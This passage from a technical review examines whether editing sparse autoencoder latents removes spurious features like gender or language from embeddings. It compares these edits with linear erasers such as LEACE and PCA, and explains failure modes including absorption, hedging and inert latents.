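SCR therefore loses the main advantage of SHIFT, which needs no gender labels. It also omits SHIFT's retraining step. If we apply SCR's formula to the SHIFT results, retraining raises Gemma's score from 0.30 to 1.00 and Pythia's from 0.86 to 1.00. A low SCR score may thus mean that the classifier head no longer suits the edited embeddings, even when the edit has left the profession information intact.

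*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports scores for several public SAEs, averaged over five runs. These SAEs include two for Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and one for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000.

| Latents removed | SCR: Gemma 16k | SCR: Gemma 65k | SCR: Llama | TPP: Gemma 16k | TPP: Gemma 65k | TPP: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.121 | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
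| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 | 0.182 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.157 | 0.062 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.241 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.127 |

None of these edits closes half the gap to the oracle. Removing only a few latents gives even lower TPP scores. Removing 10 latents from the larger Gemma SAE lowers the intended probe's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points more than the other probes' accuracy, so a profession is evidently not stored in a handful of latents that we can switch off.

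The smaller Gemma SAE does better on SCR when we remove 10 or 50 latents. *SAEBench* found the same tendency across most types of SAE, with Matryoshka SAEs as the main exception. It suggests this happens because larger dictionaries split a feature into many narrower ones, so a fixed number of latents covers less of it. Removing more latents did not eliminate the larger SAEs' disadvantage.

### Are the benchmarks reliable?

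Chanin's audit, published in May 2026, recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. It tested the benchmarks in three ways.

The first test repeated each benchmark on the same SAE with different random seeds. For SCR with 10 latents removed, two single-run scores must differ by about 0.031 before we can be reasonably confident that one SAE is better. For TPP with 50 removed, the threshold is 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. These thresholds come from one SAE, but they suggest that OrtSAE's lead over BatchTopK in the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues, 0.322 to 0.308, could easily be noise. Matryoshka scored 0.385, and its lead over both is harder to dismiss as noise.

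Chanin also measured scores during SAE training. With 500 latents removed, scores on both benchmarks got worse as training went on. With only 10 removed, SCR still declined for two of the four SAEs in the main comparison. Training should improve an SAE, so a benchmark whose scores worsen during training is probably measuring something other than quality.

The third test used artificial embeddings made from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could check how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered the true directions. The table gives the rank correlation between this recovery and the SAEs' scores on each benchmark.

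| Latents removed | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

SCR looks reasonable when it removes 10 latents, but it still ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Its correlation at that setting also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the artificial data. TPP's positive correlations are not reassuring either, because its correlation on a second measure, whether latents fire on the right inputs, was negative at all three settings.

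The fixed number of removals may explain part of SCR's failure. A perfect dictionary stores a single spurious feature in one latent, so removing ten latents also deletes nine others. A worse dictionary may spread the feature over all ten, so that removing them deletes less useful information. If so, SCR penalises an SAE for separating features well, especially when hundreds of latents are removed.

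However, the benchmarks detect badly broken dictionaries. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE, so that each latent fired as before but contributed the wrong direction, SCR with 10 latents fell from 0.208 to −0.002. The score on a standard test that probes the latents barely changed. So the improvement in the probe depends on subtracting suitable directions. The SCR scores support the claim that latent edits can remove some of a spurious signal, but they are a poor basis for ranking SAEs.

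Researchers still use both SCR and TPP. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, repeatedly trained Pythia-160M on its own output and compared it with a copy trained on real text. After five rounds, SCR was worse for the model trained on its own output at most numbers of latents removed, while the difference in TPP was small or changed direction. The two benchmarks would therefore lead to different conclusions about the damage from self-training.

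### Removing nine latents

In July 2026, Hoang and colleagues published a test with a better control for the choice of latents. They used Gemma-2-2B on tasks that require following a pattern in the prompt. In the Word Content task, for example, the prompt assigns an arbitrary label to each of several sets of words. The model has to find one of those sets among distracting words and give its label.

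For each task, they selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples and consistently active across versions of the prompt. They zeroed these latents at the last token and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. They tested only examples the model had answered correctly, so accuracy before the edit was 100%.

They then zeroed 20 random sets of latents of the same size, choosing ones that fired about as often and as strongly as the selected latents. This avoids the weakness of SHIFT's random baseline. The results below are for a TopK SAE.

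| Task | Latents zeroed | Accuracy, selected latents | Average accuracy, matched random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing a rule | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Zeroing nine selected latents reduced accuracy on Word Content from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing similar random latents left it at 93.6%. Zeroing the selected latents also did more damage than zeroing random ones in every other combination of task and SAE, although the difference was only 2.6 percentage points for copying with a ReLU SAE.

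The loss of accuracy depends on which latents we remove. Removing nine similarly active latents instead does not have the same effect, so the loss is not just a general reaction to disturbing the embedding. But removing a spurious feature safely also requires preserving other abilities, and Hoang and colleagues did not report how each edit affected the other tasks. There is reason to expect some spillover, because we can calculate from the overlap they report that four of the five latents for copying are also among the nine for Word Content.

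In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller used attribution to find latents in Gemma-2-9B that contributed to race and gender stereotypes about professions. Removing those latents reduced the stereotyping without making the model worse at a second task, recognising demographic groups from names. This is closer to the selectivity that a safe edit needs. The model still had the demographic information, so the edit met the aim of stopping a particular use of an attribute without making the attribute unreadable.

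## Do latent edits beat linear erasers on document and image embeddings?

In the biography experiments, researchers could retrain the classifier's head after an edit. A search engine usually has no head to retrain. It ranks documents by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the query's, so every direction affects the score, and no later step can learn to ignore an unwanted attribute or compensate for a clumsy edit.

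### One vector per document

A document-embedding model typically averages its token vectors into one vector, a step called pooling. An SAE for these embeddings has the same encoder and decoder as before, but each training example is a whole document's vector. Image models such as CLIP also produce one vector per image.

Pooling leaves fewer training examples and puts more features into each one. *LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a very large SAE, which has 262,144 latents for a 1,024-dimensional embedding and was trained on 96 million passages in ten languages. An average passage activates about 3,450 latents, more than three times the number of dimensions, so even if we knew which latents were active, many combinations of activation values would give the same embedding. Sparsity is therefore not enough to determine the activations, and the amount that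 the SAE attributes to language depends heavily on how its encoder was trained.

Kiepura and colleagues instead trained a small SAE on each corpus. The SAE for a collection of Swiss court decisions had 3,072 latents, with 32 active per document, and was trained on only about 4,200 documents.

### Why language and source distort a search

Suppose an embedding is the sum of a content part and a language part that are perpendicular. The dot product of a query and a document is then their content match plus their language match. Two Chinese texts get a bonus equal to the squared length of the Chinese part, whatever they are about. The bonus makes no difference when all the documents are in one language, but in a mixed collection it can rank an irrelevant Chinese passage above a relevant French one for a Chinese query. The source of a document can cause the same problem, because summaries from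 one publisher share a style.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect on Belebele, a reading-comprehension dataset with 488 passages in each of ten languages. Each question has ten correct passages, one per language. For Chinese questions, they retrieved the top 20 passages and set aside the correct ones. An average of 17.4 incorrect passages remained, of which 17.0 were in Chinese.

Whether language information is spurious depends on the task. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, point out that this information is a nuisance in semantic search, but researchers strengthen it when they want a model to answer in a chosen language. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that their edit may cause a search to return passages that the user can't read.

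### Removing language with labels

Their method, LangSAE, works as follows:

1. Record how often each latent fires on texts in each language.
2. Call a latent frequent in a language if it fires on at least 99.9% of that language's texts.
3. For a Chinese text, set to zero the latents that are frequent only in Chinese, and also those that are frequent in two or more languages.
4. Decode the result and rescale it to length one.

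The edit discards the reconstruction error, which matters little because it accounts for only 0.2% of the variance. The table gives the average nDCG@20, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when correct passages appear near the top of the first 20 results. XQuAD is a second multilingual dataset. All-but-the-Top is an older method that deletes the leading principal components, the directions along which embeddings vary most.

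| Method | Belebele | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| All-but-the-Top | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| SAE reconstruction, no latents removed | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| LangSAE | 0.653 | 0.861 |

LangSAE improved retrieval by about a fifth on both datasets. For Chinese questions on Belebele, the score doubled from 0.340 to 0.695, and the share of incorrect passages that were in Chinese fell from 98% to 40%. For Russian questions, the score rose only from 0.274 to 0.277.

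The gain depends heavily on which latents are removed. Lowering the threshold from 99.9% to 99.7% reduced the Belebele score to 0.482, worse than no edit, and lowering it to 99.5% gave 0.087. Kim and colleagues report this comparison only on the two test datasets, so 99.9% may work better on those datasets than on others. On a second embedding model, jina-embeddings-v3, the Belebele score rose only from 0.540 to 0.543, and the score for Arabic questions fell slightly. The XQuAD score rose from 0.741 to 0.756, but reconstruction without removing any latents already gave 0.753.

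Removing only the latents that were frequent in a single language made retrieval worse, with a score of 0.518. The improvement depended on also removing latents that fire on nearly every text in several languages. These latents may still carry language information if they fire more strongly in some languages than in others. Alternatively, they may encode something common to almost all texts, so that removing them makes the embeddings easier to tell apart. The weak results for All-but-the-Top are some evidence against the second explanation.

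LangSAE is also closer to a linear eraser than it looks. Whenever a latent is active, its activation is a linear function of the embedding plus a constant. A latent that is frequent in Chinese is active on at least 99.9% of Chinese texts, so zeroing it applies the same affine map to nearly all of them. In theory, the main advantage of a latent edit is that it leaves an embedding unchanged when the feature is absent, but this rarely applies to these latents.

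Kim and colleagues did not compare LangSAE with LEACE, or with subtracting the average embedding of a text's language, although both methods need only the language labels that LangSAE already uses. LEACE needs them only for fitting, while LangSAE needs the language of every text it edits. A linear method would also need less computation, because LangSAE's encoder alone has 256 times as many weights as a full linear map on the same embeddings. LangSAE is still fast, taking 0.04 milliseconds per text, compared with 0.82 to embed the text again.

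### Removing language and source without labels

Kiepura and colleagues compared SAE directions with linear alternatives on six corpora. Three are multilingual: news articles about the same events, Swiss court decisions and Swiss laws. The other three mix sources: summaries of US Supreme Court cases, congressional bills with tweets, and a policy collection of bills, executive orders and newspaper articles.

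They tested three methods that use no language or source labels. The first deletes the leading principal component. The second groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and gives the clusters to LEACE as if they were labels. The third uses an SAE:

1. Rank the SAE's latents by how much their firing reveals about the k-means cluster.
2. Take the decoder directions of the top 32.
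3. Compute the dot product of every training embedding with each of these directions.
4. Fit LEACE to remove those 32 numbers from the embeddings.

The result is one fixed affine map, applied to every document whether or not the chosen latents fire on it. The map never subtracts a latent's activation. The experiment therefore tests SAE directions and doesn't show whether zeroing latents would do better.

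The next table shows results with multilingual E5-small, a 384-dimensional embedding model. Leakage is the AUROC of a new linear probe for language or source. Recall is the share of searches that find the matching document in the top ten. Purity measures how well clusters of the edited embeddings match topics.

| Method | Swiss decisions: leakage | Swiss decisions: recall | US cases: leakage | US cases: recall | Policy: leakage | Policy: purity |
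|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.999 | 0.492 | 0.999 | 0.626 | 1.000 | 0.242 |
| One principal component | 0.906 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.721 | 0.892 | 0.318 |
| LEACE with clusters | 0.577 | 0.969 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.879 | 0.320 |
| LEACE with SAE directions | 0.615 | 0.916 | 0.727 | 0.770 | 0.713 | 0.263 |
| LEACE with true labels | 0.577 | 0.969 | 0.615 | 0.800 | 0.658 | 0.352 |

LEACE with true labels did better than the SAE directions on every measure in the table, and on everything Kiepura and colleagues measured for the other three corpora. This is unsurprising, because the SAE method had no labels. LEACE with k-means clusters in place of true labels is a fairer comparison. On both Swiss corpora, its scores matched those with true labels to three decimal places, because texts in different languages form such distinct groups that k-means finds the languages.

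The Swiss collections also suit LEACE because they contain every text in all three languages, so language is independent of content and β is zero. LEACE therefore avoids the damage it causes when the unwanted attribute is associated with the task. Kiepura and colleagues say they did not study such correlations.

Clusters fail when the attribute isn't a prominent part of the embedding. With a different embedding model, MiniLM, clusters of the US case summaries had little to do with their source. Leakage was 0.950 after cluster-based LEACE, 0.860 with the SAE directions, and 0.611 with true labels. Across ten embedding models, the SAE directions often reduced leakage the most of the three label-free methods. But the clusters improved retrieval or topic purity at least as much, on average, on all five corpora where either was measured. On the policy collection, the average improvement was 0.003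 for the SAE directions and 0.123 for the clusters.

One of the ten models was multilingual E5-large, the main model in the LangSAE experiments. On the news articles, cluster-based LEACE raised its recall by 0.166 without language labels, and deleting a single principal component raised it by 0.141. These gains can't be compared directly with LangSAE's because the corpora differ, but they suggest that a linear baseline could have achieved much of the same improvement.

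### Edits of equal size

The SAE method deletes 32 dimensions, while LEACE with three languages removes two and deleting the leading principal component removes one. Removing more dimensions tends to reduce leakage whichever directions are chosen, because a probe has fewer dimensions left in which to find traces of the attribute. Comparing the SAE's leakage of 0.615 with the 0.906 after deleting one component would therefore credit the SAE for the size of its edit.

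Kiepura and colleagues therefore measured an edit's size as the average squared distance it moves an embedding, divided by the embeddings' average squared distance from their mean. On the Swiss decisions, the SAE-based edit had a size of 0.36, the same as deleting the leading 22 or 23 principal components.

| Corpus | Leakage: SAE | Leakage: matched PCA | Utility: SAE | Utility: matched PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
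| Swiss decisions | 0.616 | 0.600 | 0.914 | 0.882 |
| Swiss laws | 0.674 | 0.665 | 0.939 | 0.926 |
| Policy | 0.713 | 0.687 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
| US cases | 0.727 | 0.677 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| News | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| US cases, MiniLM | 0.840 | 0.789 | 0.713 | 0.735 |

Utility is recall, except for the policy collection, where it is purity. Matched principal component analysis (PCA) leaked less on average than the SAE directions in all six settings, although the difference on news was uncertain. Its utility was lower in the first three settings, about the same in the next two, and higher in the last. The SAE directions may therefore preserve meaning slightly better on some corpora, but they remove less of the attribute.

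Both edits are larger than necessary for the Swiss decisions. The three language averages lie in a plane, so two directions can account for all the differences between them. The first two principal components capture 99% of the relevant subspace, and deleting only those two gave a recall of 0.968 and a leakage of 0.634. Matching the size of another method's edit helps isolate the effect of the directions, but a practical comparison should also let each method use its best size.

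The size of an edit also depends on whether it is measured by the distance it moves the embeddings or by the number of dimensions it deletes. Principal components capture as much variance as possible, so PCA can move the embeddings as far as the SAE edit does while deleting about ten fewer dimensions. If both edits had deleted the same number of dimensions, the PCA edit would have moved the embeddings farther.

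### What the SAE contributed

Kiepura and colleagues tested whether the choice of latents mattered by replacing the top 32 with random ones from the same SAE. On the Swiss decisions, leakage rose only from 0.616 to 0.630. Ranking latents by the true language labels reduced leakage by at most 0.005. Random directions from outside the SAE did much worse, leaving leakage at 0.781 even when matched for size. So the SAE's directions were useful as a set, but selecting the "language latents" among them made little difference.

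This result is partly due to the small number of candidate latents. The researchers considered only latents that fired on 2–98% of documents, which left 76 to 93 candidates for the Swiss decisions, so a random choice of 32 included over a third of them. When a less sparse SAE provided nearly 1,500 candidates, random selection increased leakage by 0.063 instead of about 0.015. Selection should matter even more in a dictionary as large as LangSAE's.

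A second control shows that how researchers use a direction can matter more than where it came from. Kiepura and colleagues projected out the 32 selected decoder directions instead of fitting LEACE. Leakage on the Swiss decisions stayed at 0.998, so the other 352 dimensions still contained enough information to identify the language almost perfectly.

LEACE avoids this by removing everything that covaries with the selected readings. It multiplies each decoder direction by the covariance of the embeddings, which converts a filter into a pattern, and deletes the resulting directions. When the researchers projected out those same directions without LEACE, leakage and recall were unchanged. Multiplying by the covariance also tilts a direction towards the leading principal components, which may be why the SAE-based edit behaved so much like matched PCA.

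The projection that left leakage at 0.998 still raised recall from 0.492 to 0.894. The same-language bonus depends on the squared length of the embedding's language part. If an edit shrinks that part to a tenth of its length, the bonus falls to a hundredth of its size, but a probe can still detect the language by using larger weights.

As a third control, the researchers measured collateral damage by fitting edits on one corpus and applying them unchanged to five unrelated legal search tasks. The SAE-based edits lowered average nDCG@10 by 0.007 to 0.020, depending on the corpus and embedding model, and matched PCA lowered it by 0.006 to 0.017. Smaller edits generally did less harm. On this evidence, SAE edits protected unrelated information no better than deleting principal components did.

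### Image embeddings

Some image experiments set individual latents to zero. In *TEVI*, Mahajan, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of CLIP on synthetic images of digits that varied in six attributes, such as colour and stroke thickness. The attributes had 26 possible values in total, but the embedding had only 18 dimensions. The researchers gave an SAE one latent per value and fixed each latent's decoder direction to CLIP's text embedding for that value, so only the encoder was trained.

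Zeroing the three latents for stroke thickness reduced accuracy on that attribute nearly to chance, while accuracy on the other five stayed close to its original level. This is the selective removal that latent edits are supposed to achieve, even though 26 directions in 18 dimensions must overlap. But the test favoured latent edits because the researchers supplied the correct features. They also measured accuracy by comparing the edited embeddings with fixed text embeddings, so a newly trained probe might still have recovered stroke thickness.

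Mahajan and colleagues then let the SAE learn its own directions, and trained a small network to select which latents to keep based on a caption. Attributes missing from the caption again fell to near chance. A similar network that masked the embedding's original coordinates had almost no effect. The comparison is fair in that both networks learned from the same captions, but the original coordinates are a weak baseline because there is no reason for any one of them to represent stroke thickness. A linear eraser would have been a harder test.

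A method without an SAE can also remove a spurious image feature. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) reduced CLIP embeddings to 50 perpendicular directions, then rotated these so that each image depended strongly on only a few of them. This approach is similar to CEDAR's. On Waterbirds, they used text descriptions to find directions that represented backgrounds rather than bird species, and set those directions' coefficients to zero.

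The classifier compared each image with the phrases "a landbird" and "a waterbird", without any retraining. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%, and its average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 89.6%. Keeping all 50 directions gave a worst-group accuracy of 39.0%, so the improvement came from deleting the backgrounds. On a hair-colour task with celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%.

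Pont and Garth found that LEACE greatly reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They used a different classifier, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but how the directions were chosen probably explains part of the difference. LEACE used background labels that were strongly associated with bird type. Zhao and colleagues chose directions whose descriptions mentioned the same background with various species, which is closer to holding the background fixed and letting the bird vary.

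*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026) uses latent edits to create new training images. The method changes one coefficient, leaves the reconstruction error in place, and uses a diffusion model to turn the edited embedding back into an image. Bender and colleagues argue that any fixed rule, including setting the coefficient to zero, is too weak for some images and too strong for others, so they move it to the edge of its normal range.

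If the new image changes the classifier's decision, a teacher judges whether the edit altered the object itself or only a spurious feature. Images with only a spurious change keep their original label and join the training data. In one example, the method revealed that a classifier for freight and passenger cars relied on a view down a receding railway track. Retraining with edited images raised its average accuracy across combinations of car type and track from 96.4% to 97.2%.

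Bender and colleagues report that this repair beats corrections that use metadata. That supports editing one direction at a time but is weak evidence for SAEs, because on some datasets they used principal directions or directions fitted to labels instead. In most of the correction experiments, the repair also had help from a teacher classifier trained on unbiased data, while the competing methods had group labels.

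### Which comparisons are matched?

A method can look better in a comparison because it used more labels or changed the embeddings more. None of these studies compares zeroing latents with a linear eraser while keeping both the number of labels and the size of the change equal.

| Comparison | Same supervision? | Same edit size? | Zeroes or changes latents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangSAE and All-but-the-Top | No, only LangSAE uses language labels | No | Yes, but almost linearly |
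| SAE directions and matched PCA (Kiepura and colleagues) | Yes, neither uses labels | Yes | No |
| SAE directions and LEACE with true labels (Kiepura and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Masking latents and masking coordinates (Mahajan and colleagues) | Yes, both use captions | No | Yes |
| Deleting background directions and no edit (Zhao and colleagues) | No, only the edit uses text descriptions | No | No SAE |
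| Retraining on edited images and metadata-based correction (Bender and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, in the SAE versions |

Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison that involves adding an attribute instead of removing one. The benchmark CLaS-Bench tests how well researchers can make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Adding a difference of means computed from the model's own embeddings scored 84.5, while using one computed from SAE latents scored 42.3. Both methods used language labels and the same nominal strength, but they edited different layers, so the 42-point gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

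## Why can a latent edit miss its target or damage other features?

When Kim and colleagues slightly lowered their threshold for choosing language latents, the edit went from greatly improving retrieval to making it worse. Latent edits can be this sensitive because each one subtracts zᵢdᵢ, an activation times a decoder direction, and training doesn't guarantee that either is right. If zᵢ is zero on a woman's biography, the edit leaves gender in place. If dᵢ includes part of the profession feature, the edit removes that too. Even when both are right, some gender information remains if the embedding also encodes it in components the edit doesn't change.

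### Splitting

When a larger dictionary splits a feature among several latents, anyone editing that feature has to find all of them. *A is for Absorption* reports that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B has one latent for words starting with "l" and another for words starting with "L". The paper doesn't treat this as a serious problem, because both latents are easy to find.

But missing one of a concept's latents can be worse than leaving the embedding alone. Suppose "woman" splits into one latent for clinical biographies and another for academic ones, and we zero only the clinical latent. This removes gender from the biographies of female nurses but not from those of female professors. A head that uses gender as evidence of nursing will still misclassify the professors, and it now has less evidence for identifying the nurses.

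Splitting doesn't require the model to have finer features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two clusters, in which a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two latents.

### Absorption

Suppose the word "matron" appears only in women's biographies. "Woman" is then a general feature, and "matron" is a specific one that implies it. Let the perpendicular unit vectors v and m be the directions for "woman" and "matron". If absorption occurs, the woman latent does not fire when the matron latent does, and the matron latent's decoder direction includes v.

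Shi and colleagues write out the steps between the two solutions, using a number δ between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | v − δm | v |
| Matron | m | m + δv |

For a matron's biography, v + m, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is (1 − δ)v + (m + δv), which equals v + m for every δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as δ rises. Fixing the length of the decoder directions makes this reduction smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

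At δ = 1, the edits have these results:

| Biography | Before | Zero the woman latent | Zero the matron latent | Ideal edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a matron | v | 0 | v | 0 |
| Matron | v + m | v + m | 0 | m |

Zeroing the woman latent doesn't remove gender from a matron's embedding, because that latent is inactive for matrons. Zeroing the matron latent does remove her gender, but it also removes good evidence that she is a nurse. Zeroing both latents has the same effect on her embedding as zeroing the matron latent alone.

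*A is for Absorption* found a real case in Gemma-2-2B. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which it fires.) This latent did not fire on the word "short", but a latent for that word did. The "short" latent's decoder direction had about a fifth of the main latent's cosine with an S probe, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

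When the researchers zeroed the "short" latent, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. After they projected the S direction out of the latent's decoder direction, zeroing the latent had no significant effect. This is convincing evidence that the latent for one word carried the letter information.

Absorption was more common in the wider and sparser dictionaries among the SAEs tested, with average rates of up to about 35%. The measure counts only cases where the main latents do not activate at all and one other latent dominates, so it probably misses many partial cases. It also covers only first letters, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated its false-positive rate.

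A person who reads a latent's strongest activations is unlikely to notice absorption, because those examples leave out the cases where the latent should have fired but didn't. SHIFT relies on this kind of reading, so it could miss part of a gender signal even if the reader judges the examples correctly.

One possible fix is to subtract only the gender part of the matron latent's contribution, z(d·v)v, which would leave exactly m in the example. But this requires an estimate of v, which correlated data can contaminate. Subtracting this part for every latent would also remove the reconstruction's whole component along v, just as projection ablation does, so the benefit comes from leaving out the latents that overlap with v only by interference.

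### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. When the dictionary is too narrow for that, a latent for one feature includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this error hedging.

In one experiment, an SAE with a single latent was trained on two perpendicular features. The first feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the second was present in a fifth of those inputs and in no others. The latent mostly represented the first feature, but its cosine with the second was about a quarter of its cosine with the first.

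We can derive this figure. If the latent uses the same direction l to encode and decode, the squared error is smallest when l is the leading eigenvector of the features' second-moment matrix:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Second feature | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The diagonal shows how often each feature occurs, and the other entries show how often two features occur together. The leading eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.24), which agrees with the experiment. A latent aligned with the first feature alone would reconstruct the embeddings less accurately.

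If the first feature is "woman" and the second is "matron", zeroing this latent has the following effect:

| Biography | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, not a matron | v | 0.05v − 0.22m |
| Matron | v + m | −0.17v + 0.72m |

The edit removes 28% of the matron signal where it is present and adds a negative one where it is absent. These two directions are perpendicular, so none of this damage comes from superposition in the embedding.

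The mixture has the same sign as the correlation between the features. When Chanin and colleagues made the second feature less common alongside the first, the latent included a negative amount of the second, so zeroing the latent would add some of that feature. A stronger sparsity penalty prevented mixing when the correlation was positive but weak, but it made no difference for negatively correlated or hierarchical features.

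To look for hedging in language-model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions. Old latents that contained no part of the new features shouldn't have moved this way. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested.

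Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which had by far the least absorption in the comparisons of dictionary overlap, contain small nested dictionaries that are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues propose adjusting how much each nested dictionary counts in the training loss. They report that this improves the balance between hedging and absorption but eliminates neither.

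### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE can have enough latents and still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire on each input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built embeddings from five perpendicular features, with an average of two active per input. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE from this correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the fifth.

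In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average. With only five latents allowed to be active, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Comparing SAEs by their reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore rank the wrong one higher. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when too few latents are active, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

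Allowing too many active latents also mixed features, though many latents remained correct. Allowing too few affected every latent. Starting an SAE with too many and gradually reducing the number gave the correct features, but an SAE that started with too few didn't fully recover.

To find the right number of active latents without knowing the features, they propose training SAEs at several sparsity levels and comparing the average absolute cosine between decoder directions. This average rises when latents mix features, and in the 50-feature test it was lowest at the true value of 11. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and small groups of latents worked best as classifiers near that same number. Public SAEs with fewer than 100 active latents are very common. Miller and colleagues used 20 and Korznikov and colleagues about 70, so their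 dictionaries may well have mixed features, although they studied different layers and used larger dictionaries.

The curve can be almost flat over a wide range, so the method is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one.

### Why spurious features are at particular risk

Both kinds of mixing depend on correlation, and a spurious feature is by definition correlated with causal ones in the classifier's training data. If the SAE learns from similar data, the woman latent will tend to include a positive amount of nursing and a negative amount of professorship. Zeroing it then pushes every woman's biography towards "professor", as deleting a contaminated difference-of-means direction does.

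However, the correlation that affects an SAE is the one in its own training data. Marks and colleagues used SAEs trained on general text, where the association is weaker than in their biased set. Kiepura and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each corpus, so any correlation between the unwanted attribute and other content in a corpus is also in that SAE's training data. Even a weak association may still cause harm, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that small correlations cause mixing when too few latents can fire.

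### Tests with known features

These toy examples have at most 50 features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial embeddings with 768 dimensions and 16,384 known features, 34 of which are active on average. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, and the benchmark also includes correlations and superposition. Every feature has a fixed direction, so nonlinear features can't explain a failure. Chanin used the same generator to audit SCR and TPP.

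The best SAEs, which were Matryoshka SAEs, reached an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features their latents matched. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. If a latent's precision and recall were both 0.88, zeroing it would miss 12% of the inputs with the feature, and 12% of the inputs it changed would not have the feature. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, so reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

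Stronger correlations between features increased the share of variance the SAEs explained and slightly reduced their F1, as we would expect from hedging. Some hedging was inevitable because the SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that ratio because SAEs for language models are probably also too narrow. They measured detection and recovery, not edits, so the benchmark doesn't directly show how much damage zeroing a latent would do.

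### Latents that never fire

Some people choose which latent to edit by finding the one whose decoder direction is closest to a known feature direction. Bal tested how often zeroing such a latent has no effect, using the toy network that compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions. For each of the 22 features that the network represented well, Bal found the closest latent in two TopK SAEs, presented the feature alone, and zeroed the latent.

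In the better SAE, with 4 active latents, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired for their feature, although their cosines with it were above 0.9999. In a degraded SAE with 13 active latents, 17 of the 22 never fired. The paper's abstract says all 17 had cosines above 0.90, and Shi and colleagues repeat this, but the detailed results name only one above that level. When Bal retrained both SAEs in a more reproducible way, of the matches with cosines above 0.90, 2 of 22 never fired for their feature in the better SAE and 3 of 18 in the degraded one. These figures are a better guide to how often a close match is useless.

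In the retrained SAEs, every inert match came from an antipodal pair that shared one latent. Better training doesn't solve this, because the latent's direction is already almost exactly right. In the first degraded SAE, by contrast, TopK seems to have zeroed most inert latents because other latents had larger activations.

Adding a multiple of a latent's direction doesn't show what removing the latent would do. Subtracting a multiple of an inert latent's direction from the embedding strongly and selectively increased the feature that the latent had failed to detect. An editor who saw only that result could wrongly conclude that zeroing the latent would remove the feature.

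Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2. Only seven had a latent with a cosine above 0.5, and one of those latents never fired, leaving too few to estimate a rate. More worryingly, a single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

### Latents with substitutes

A latent can fire and have a measurable effect but still be unnecessary, because other parts of the embedding carry the same information. If four latents each supply a quarter of the gender signal, zeroing one leaves 75% of it, which may be enough to produce the same output in a deeper network.

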